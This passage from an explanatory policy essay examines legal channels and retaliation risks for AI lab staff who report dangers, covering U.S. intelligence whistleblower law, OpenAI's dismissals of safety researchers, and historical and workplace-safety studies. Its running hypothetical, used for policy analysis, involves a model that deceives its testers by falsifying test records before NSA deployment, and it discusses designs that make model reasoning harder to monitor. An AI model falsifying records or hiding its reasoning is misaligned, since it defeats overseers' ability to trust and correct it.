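In the last version, the laboratory has adapted the model for the NSA. The tampering happened on a classified network, and the agency plans to start using the model for spying in 14 days.

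The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives a cleared employee a way to reach Congress. The main procedure, in Section 416 of Title 5, covers employees of intelligence agencies and of their contractors. PolicyRisk's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* reproduces the text. An employee working with the NSA starts with the Defense Department's inspector general, because the NSA is part of that department. A contractor's employee at the CIA would go to the inspector general of the intelligence community.

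1. She submits a written complaint and confirms that she intends to tell Congress.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the Defense Secretary receives it and has 7 days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.

The committees may therefore learn about the tampering on day 21, a week after the NSA starts using the model. The procedure does not require the agency to wait. She is allowed to tell a committee member immediately that she has filed a complaint and when, which could prompt the member to ask for it, but she is not allowed to describe its contents.

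If the inspector general does not find her credible or distorts her complaint, she can contact the committees directly. She must first send the department's head a statement through the inspector general and follow the head's instructions for contacting the committees securely. The section provides no such route if the inspector general endorses her complaint and the department's head then ignores it. She can't ask a court to enforce the deadlines either.

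Despite its name, the 1998 law mostly sets out a reporting procedure. Protection from retaliation comes from Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in 2012, and from later statutes. The directive bars reprisals that affect someone's job or clearance. In 2018 Congress extended job protection to contractors' employees who make lawful reports to an inspector general, an intelligence committee or certain senior officials. These reports can concern a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so they don't have to meet the 1998 law's narrower test.

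*Making Lawful Disclosures*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that an employee or contractor who has exhausted the agency's own review can ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an external one. A panel of three inspectors general may then examine the case, but it can only recommend a remedy, and the agency's head decides. An agency that accepts the recommendation can restore a clearance itself, but it would presumably find it harder to make a private laboratory rehire someone.

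Since December 2024, the procedure has also covered former employees and contractors who report problems from their time in the job. An engineer can still file after her company fires her, although ODNI, in an undated form, tells former staff to stop and seek advice elsewhere. Congress has also authorised people who hold classified information without a clearance to give it to an intelligence agency's inspector general, provided they follow the proper security procedures. A Canadian safety researcher who accidentally saw the NSA records could use this route.

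A cleared employee cannot lawfully give the classified details to California's attorney general, an uncleared METR researcher or the AI Office in Brussels. The EU whistleblower directive does not override laws that protect classified information. She cannot even explain the full problem to her own lawyer unless the lawyer has permission to hear it, which few lawyers have.

She could go to prison for giving the records to a journalist. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years for each offence and has no public-interest defence. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, to five years and three months for giving a news site a single report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. Grassley's bill would not help in such a case, because it protects only a "lawful act".

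### Is a dangerous model an "urgent concern"?

The procedure for reaching Congress covers only an "urgent concern". This mainly means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operations of an "intelligence activity" involving classified information. It does not include "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". The term also covers false statements to Congress and retaliation for an earlier report.

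Congress reworded the definition in December 2022 and dropped the reference to classified information. The published code doesn't show the change because another law reorganised this part a few days later using an older text. Both versions require an intelligence activity, and that requirement matters most for AI.

| What the engineer reports | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| The model falsified records, and the NSA is about to use it for spying | Probably |
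| The same model falsified records while helping to design weapons at Los Alamos | Probably not, because weapons research is not an intelligence activity |
| A classified NSA test found a fault in a model that the company is about to sell to the public | Doubtful, because the danger comes from the company's product |
| The NSA knows about a small risk and has decided to accept it | Doubtful, because officials can call it a difference of opinion |
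| Officials told the intelligence committees that the model had passed all its tests, and they knew it had not | Yes, as a false statement to Congress |

A safety hazard therefore qualifies more easily when somebody has also misled the programme's supervisors. The engineer would do better to give the inspector general the altered records and the official report that relied on them than to argue in general terms that the model is too dangerous.

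The Justice Department has interpreted the term narrowly before. In August 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found it credible and urgent. The department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the president's conduct did not relate to an intelligence activity under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence, so the director did not have to send the complaint to Congress. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's decision to release a dangerous product would be hard to fit under the term.

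Congress has since stopped officials who might want to bury a complaint from deciding whether it is an urgent concern. Inspectors general now have sole authority to make that decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022). An inspector general could interpret "intelligence activity" broadly enough to include testing a model that a spy agency will use, but no public case has settled whether the term covers such testing.

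### Do the classified channels work?

Defenders of these channels point out that they lead to people who can act. An inspector general can question officials and examine the classified records, whereas a journalist would have to guess which parts of the engineer's story were true. The intelligence committees can summon the NSA's director to a secret hearing and press for changes to the agency's budget. Reporting a fault this way also avoids showing a foreign government how to exploit it. For a model that exists only on a classified network, warning the right official privately could do more good than a newspaper article.

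The process looks worse in the official figures. In 2020 GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the inspectors general of six intelligence agencies. Over two years they had received 5,794 complaints and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. Completed investigations took an average of 113 to 410 days across the six offices, and those still open had been running for an average of 589 days. These figures cover complaints of every kind, and many may not have deserved an investigation. An inspector general can also send an urgent concern to Congress before investigating it fully. Still, laboratories replace their models every few months, so an ordinary complaint about a model might well be unresolved when the model is replaced.

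The evidence on retaliation is older and less complete. According to press reports in 2018, staff of the intelligence community's inspector general reviewed 190 reprisal complaints at six agencies and found that the agencies had sided with the complainant in only one. That case had taken 742 days. Some of the other 189 people were surely mistaken about retaliation, but such a low success rate would make a sensible employee hesitate to report a danger. The review predates much of the present system.

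The 2019 complaint can support either side. The employee filed it on 12 August, and the committees received it 44 days later, on 25 September, although the law allowed only 21 days. The delay ended only after the inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed and the dispute became public. Defenders of the process can reply that the complaint did reach Congress and had enormous consequences. But Trump fired that inspector general, Michael Atkinson, in April 2020, and in January 2025 he dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. An employee of an NSA contractor would now send her complaint to the Pentagon inspector general's office.

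Conflicts of interest can also arise later in the complaint process. If a department's head declares one, the complaint goes to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and, for the NSA, it also goes to the Defense Secretary. Clayton also leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, so he could end up handling a complaint about a project he had promoted.

Staff also need to understand the rules before they can trust them. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* reports that some transparency advocates find the agencies' internal processes too unclear to reassure prospective whistleblowers. A machine-learning engineer who spends a few months at the NSA is even less likely than a career intelligence officer to know which inspector general to approach.

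### Possible repairs

Grassley's bill would help people without classified information the most, but it would leave a gap for outside evaluators. The bill protects people paid by an employer, and METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so its researchers might have no protection if a laboratory punished them for warning the government. Congress could close the gap by covering anyone who examines a model under an agreement with its developer.

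For classified facts, the most direct fix would be to extend the definition of "urgent concern" to any substantial danger from an AI system the government uses, even if no intelligence activity is involved. Congress could also let an employee go straight to the committees when an agency head misses the seven-day deadline.

Another possibility is a cleared ombudsman, an independent official with technical staff who could hear from both company and government employees. Inspectors general have broad powers, but they may not have staff who can distinguish between a model that hides its behaviour and a broken logging program. An ombudsman could also spare the engineer from working out whether her problem belongs to the Pentagon, the Energy Department or California. However, an office that collected reports of the worst faults in every secret model would be a prime target for foreign spies. The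 ombudsman would also need protection from dismissal, or the office would have the same weakness as the inspectors general. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill creates such an office.

Congress or the president could also limit the classification of safety findings. The executive order on classification already forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to avoid embarrassment. A cleared employee can formally challenge a classification, but the agency normally has 60 days to answer. A total ban on classifying safety findings would go too far, since a full account of a fault might expose an intelligence operation or show attackers how to exploit the model.

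A narrower rule could require the agency to write an unclassified summary whenever a model deceives its testers, and to send it to the developer's safety team within days. The developer could then look for the same fault in the public version. A summary such as "The model altered its test records in 3 of 50 runs" would not reveal whom the NSA was spying on. The agency might object that it would still reveal that the agency uses the model, but this objection is weak once the government has acknowledged the contract.

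None of these changes would stop a deployment that is 14 days away. To do that, an inspector general or ombudsman would need the power to order a short pause, perhaps ten days, while someone competent examined the evidence. Commanders would reasonably want an exception for wartime emergencies. The law would have to say who can declare an emergency, because otherwise the managers or officials the engineer is complaining about could declare one to avoid the pause.

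## What tighter security does to disagreement inside a laboratory

An employee who finds a danger will often think about what happened to colleagues who complained before she thinks about the law. If the last one was fired and escorted out of the building, she may wait for someone else to speak up. Measures meant to catch spies can therefore discourage loyal staff from raising concerns, because investigators looking for stolen secrets also find people who talked to outsiders about safety.

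OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees around 1 October 2026 is the best-documented recent example. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, describes an inquiry by OpenAI's own security team, and no published account mentions an intelligence agency. Aristedes Mahairas, the former FBI official, heads corporate security at OpenAI, but his role in the inquiry, if any, is not public. The case is therefore evidence of how a company controls information, not of what happens when an agency embeds its officers.

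### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were alignment researchers, and Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. All three wanted to preserve people's ability to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. Some newer designs let a model reason more internally and write down fewer steps, which may make it more capable but makes it harder to monitor.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, and by August he and others at the company had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

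Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt was helping METR read the logs. They exchanged messages on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had complained inside the company that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI said that its vice-president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property.

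On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its investigators asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

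They all deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The table lists the reasons they say OpenAI gave them, with their replies.

| Employee | Reason reportedly given | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
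| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details first and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

Wang's case involved access to the executive's inbox and had little to do with evaluators. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting. She says she later asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't, and her phone mixed the two inboxes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

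Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI fired them for reasons other than the ones it gave them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes a post in which Korbak wrote that he thinks the company fired him for months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' thinking. Balesni believes it fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If they are right, OpenAI used their contacts with evaluators as a pretext.

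OpenAI has consistently denied this. On 9 October its research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not publish the details or link the firings to METR. It later said that Signal was not an approved tool, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

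The company's tolerance of other critics gives its account some support. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, so managers who wanted to punish dissent in general could have targeted hundreds of other people. In September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

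OpenAI, however, has not publicly identified a rule that any of the three broke, and they say they received no written explanation. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because investigators could not read what the researchers had deleted and the researchers could not use it to prove their innocence. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni later raised a third possibility, which he said part of him would prefer, that paranoid, exhausted people had carried out the investigation badly.

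### What colleagues could learn from it

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance. But employees who were afraid would probably not say so under their own names, so the shortage of public testimony does not refute him.

In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that unclear rules are a large part of the problem. Procedures for the Hugging Face investigation were changing while it was under way, and the three believed their conduct fitted the norms of the time. A colleague who reads both sides' statements cannot tell whether the offence was using Signal, deleting messages, talking to Greenblatt or something that has not been made public. The safest response is to avoid all of them. The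 dismissals could therefore discourage legitimate contact with evaluators even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for each one.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private. He thinks it would then have to reassure staff through its conduct, because any company would claim to welcome debate, whether it did or not.

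OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models monitorable and letting independent evaluators work inside the company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, stating that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. The researchers had feared that their dismissal would become an excuse to end METR's work, but in November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. Critics found the assessors' access to staff too narrow.

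According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what information the three had shared, why sharing it justified dismissal and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI answered.

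The lawmakers also wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees spoke up and it made no difference. Protecting people from dismissal does not help much if managers can ignore them.

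California sued OpenAI in mid-November. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture put growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability. No court has yet tested that claim.

### OpenAI's earlier disputes

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview two months later.

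He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had checked for sensitive material and then shared with three outside researchers for comment. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board his memo about weak defences against foreign spies, and had told him he was fired rather than warned because of the memo. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

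Aschenbrenner was asking for tighter security, not more openness. If his account is right, a company trying to stop leaks drove out someone who had warned of a weakness in its security. Security teams need employees to report such weaknesses, and employees are less likely to do so if criticism of security counts as disloyalty.

OpenAI had advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to watch its staff by mid-January 2024, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. That was several months before Paul Nakasone joined and more than a year before Mahairas did, so this monitoring is hard to attribute to either man.

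A month after those dismissals, Vox revealed that OpenAI was giving departing employees an agreement that barred them for life from disparaging the company and also barred them from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

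Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. OpenAI said it had never taken any back, and it released former staff from the non-disparagement terms. The threat could have kept people quiet without being carried out, and nobody outside the company would know who had wanted to speak but signed instead. Senator Schatz's office later wrote to OpenAI to ask what its policies against retaliation were and who oversaw its whistleblower channels.

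On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six of the 13 signed anonymously. They asked companies to make four promises:

- to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
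- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the most controversial because it would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that staff would still have a duty to avoid unnecessary disclosure, and said that staff should use internal channels once adequate ones existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited newspaper coverage of the insiders' warning in a letter to Altman.

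### When the state holds the secrets

Critics can lose their jobs, and a government can also classify what they wrote. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked on the atomic bomb in Chicago, drafted a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the final version, dated 17 July.

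Szilard sent the petition through official channels so that nobody could accuse him of breaking secrecy. It went to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, and then to the Army. General Leslie Groves received it on 25 July, the day the order to use the bomb went out. He held it until 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, and then passed it to the War Secretary's office. Truman was in Europe and apparently never saw it.

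The petition would probably not have changed his decision even if it had arrived in time. The Army's treatment of it after the bombing is more troubling, because by then the world knew the weapon existed. When Szilard asked permission to publish the petition, the Army classified it as secret. One reason an Army officer gave was that the text implied damaging dissension inside the project. The public could not read it until 1961. By contrast, Korbak and his colleagues published their letter about a week after OpenAI fired them.

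The government can use a clearance against an adviser whose opinions become unwelcome, as Oppenheimer's case shows. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, and its charges included his opposition to the bomb as well as his past Communist associations.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired.

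The commission's majority based its decision on his associations and character, and said it was not punishing him for his advice on the hydrogen bomb. It had some grounds for doubt, since he admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the hearing was unfair, because the FBI had tapped his conversations with his lawyers, and his lawyers could not see some of the documents the other side used.

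In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She did so because the commission had broken its own rules, and she did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

When Oppenheimer lost his clearance, he kept his job as head of a research institute in Princeton but could no longer advise the government on its secret weapons. A laboratory engineer who works full-time on a classified contract might lose her livelihood as well, and another laboratory could not restore her access by hiring her. The threat of losing a clearance is therefore a stronger deterrent to dissent than the threat of being fired, at least for people whose work is mostly classified.

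### What studies of hazardous work found

Hospitals provide better evidence than famous physicists do, because researchers can compare many teams. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight units at two hospitals over six months. She surveyed the staff about their teams, while trained investigators counted the errors. She expected well-led, cooperative units to make fewer errors.

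Detected errors ranged from about 2 to about 24 per thousand patient-days, and the rates tended to be higher in units where nurses rated their managers more favourably. A second researcher, who did not know these results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. Edmondson concluded that people in the open units were more willing to reveal mistakes, so investigators found more of them. The study covered eight units, too few to settle the matter, and it could not prove that leadership caused the difference.

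*The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin, Erez and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial, which gives firmer evidence of cause. In the trial, 24 neonatal intensive-care teams in Israel treated a simulated premature baby whose condition suddenly worsened. Before and during the exercise, half the teams heard a supposed foreign expert make mildly insulting remarks about Israeli medicine, while the others heard neutral remarks. Independent judges who did not know which teams had heard the insults scored the teams on a five-point scale.

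| | Neutral remarks | Rude remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Treatment procedures | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The insulted teams shared less information and asked each other for help less often, which explained part of the difference. The expert who insulted them had no power to fire them. The trial is good evidence that hostility from authority can make skilled professionals share less of what they know, though it is a weak basis for predicting the effect of a leak investigation, since it tested only a rude visitor.

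Fear may do the most harm where need-to-know rules already limit how many people can see a fault. In a hypothetical example, ten people would notice a problem in an open laboratory but only three in a compartmentalized one. Each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it in normal times, and a 10 per cent chance after a firing that frightens staff.

| Chance that at least one person reports | Ten people notice | Three people notice |
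|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 97% | 66% |
| After a frightening dismissal | 65% | 27% |

The chance of a report is about two in three with either change alone and about one in four with both. The calculation assumes that people decide independently. In reality they watch each other, so one dismissal could silence everyone, or one colleague who speaks up could encourage the rest.

### How a laboratory could measure the effect

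A laboratory that tightens its security could measure the effect on dissent by surveying its staff before the change and every few months afterwards. The survey could ask whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past three months, if so why, and whether they knew which outsiders they were allowed to talk to. These questions would be more useful than "Do you feel safe speaking up?", which people answer with whatever sounds right.

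In July 1945, Compton had the Chicago laboratory poll 150 scientists on how to use the bomb. The most popular option, with 46 per cent, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. That phrase could mean dropping the bomb on a city or on an empty site, so the poll did not settle the main disagreement.

Anonymity is also hard to guarantee. A safety team may have only one Canadian woman who works on biology, and a few background questions would identify her. An outside organisation should hold the answers, and the laboratory should get results only for larger groups. After an investigation that included personal phones, some staff would not trust a survey run by their employer, and a falling response rate would be a warning sign.

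Incident reports are useful if managers remember Edmondson's result. A rise may mean that the models have become more dangerous or that staff have become more honest about problems, and a fall after new security rules may mean that staff are reporting fewer of the problems they see. An anonymous survey can help separate these explanations by comparing how many problems staff saw with how many they reported. *Accident Under-Reporting among Employees* (Probst and Estrada, 2010) made this comparison for 425 workers in five dangerous industries and found about 2.5 unreported accidents for every reported one, with worse under-reporting where the safety climate was poor. If that ratio rose at a laboratory after a dismissal, it would be much better evidence of a chilling effect than anything now public about OpenAI.

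Departures are easier to count but harder to interpret. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned shortly before the October firings and criticised the company in The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). One resignation with stated reasons can be more informative than a yearly total. A safety team that normally loses ten people a year would lose 15 or more about one year in twelve by chance alone. If exit agreements allowed it, an outsider's interviews with departing staff would help to explain the numbers.

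The best test would be to introduce a new rule in some teams first. If concealed concerns rose in those teams and stayed level elsewhere, the rule would be the likely cause. A laboratory could also record each warning, who received it and what they did about it. Such a record would have been useful for the warnings about monitoring that two employees reportedly gave before the Hugging Face attack.

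### Leaks damage trust too

The security team has a good reply to much of this, which is that managers who expect leaks tell fewer people what is going on. An executive who thinks every sensitive discussion will appear in The Information will hold it with three people instead of thirty, and the safety team may not be included. OpenAI had just found a hidden recorder in a conference room when it dismissed the researchers, so its fear of losing secrets had some basis, though the leak inquiry had begun earlier.

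Korbak and colleagues themselves wrote that a leak did harm, because the article about Astra undermined their work on an agreement between companies to limit designs that people cannot monitor. Rivals who learn that such a design makes a model stronger have a reason to copy it. Evaluators also need confidentiality, because no company will show METR its training records if it expects a competitor to see them.

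Existing law does not protect employees who share confidential information with private safety groups, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks it probably shouldn't (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He argued that these groups have no public mandate and that an employee could choose a friendly one to justify almost any disclosure. He added that this did not make OpenAI's dismissals right, and he withheld judgement on them because the facts were unknown.

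Clear rules would serve both sides better than protecting every leak. Anthropic tells staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers likely to leak. A researcher may dislike that exception, but she knows about it before she talks to METR. The three former OpenAI employees asked for rules of this kind, and Mowshowitz regards them as an important early test of the company.

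Clear rules are not enough, since a clear rule could still forbid all contact with evaluators. Denmark set a more promising example in 2001 with a law that let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes without punishment, except in serious cases such as gross negligence. Reports rose from about 15 to 980 in the first year. The law also kept the reports confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which made controllers more willing to speak.

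A laboratory could adopt something similar. It could name the approved channels, state which information must never leave the laboratory, and promise not to punish honest mistakes that employees report promptly. It could also give anyone it dismisses for a leak written reasons and let someone outside the management chain review the decision. Under such rules, OpenAI could still fire a person who gave Astra's design to a reporter, and Korbak would have known beforehand whether he could use Signal to talk to METR's team.
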